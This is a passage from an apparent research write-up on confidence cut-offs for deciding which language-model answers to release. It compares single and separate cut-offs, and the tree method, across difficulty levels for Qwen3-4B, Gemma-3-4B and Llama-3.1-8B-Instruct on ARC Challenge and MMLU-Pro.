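The 47% figure makes a single cut-off look worse than it is. Qwen3-4B's average error with one cut-off was 9.9%, so many of the trials above 10% probably exceeded it only slightly. The difficulty levels also came from the same confidence score as the cut-off, which makes a shift towards "hard" questions especially damaging. When Salem and colleagues defined difficulty by another model's score, the error still exceeded 10% in 31% to 39% of trials with a single cut-off, compared with 2% to 7% with separate cut-offs.

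Most of the protection came from releasing fewer answers. Salem and colleagues set a single cut-off that released exactly as many answers as the full tree, and it protected the worst-off difficulty level about equally well in five of six comparisons. An operator could not have set that cut-off without first running the tree, so the tree is still useful for finding a safe cut-off.

These results don't test the law example, because they come from a version of ARC Challenge that has no subject labels. MMLU-Pro has them, but Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B were wrong on more than 56% of its questions, and the method released none of their answers at a 10% limit. It released a few of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's answers, but the worst group still exceeded the limit by 1.4 percentage points on average.
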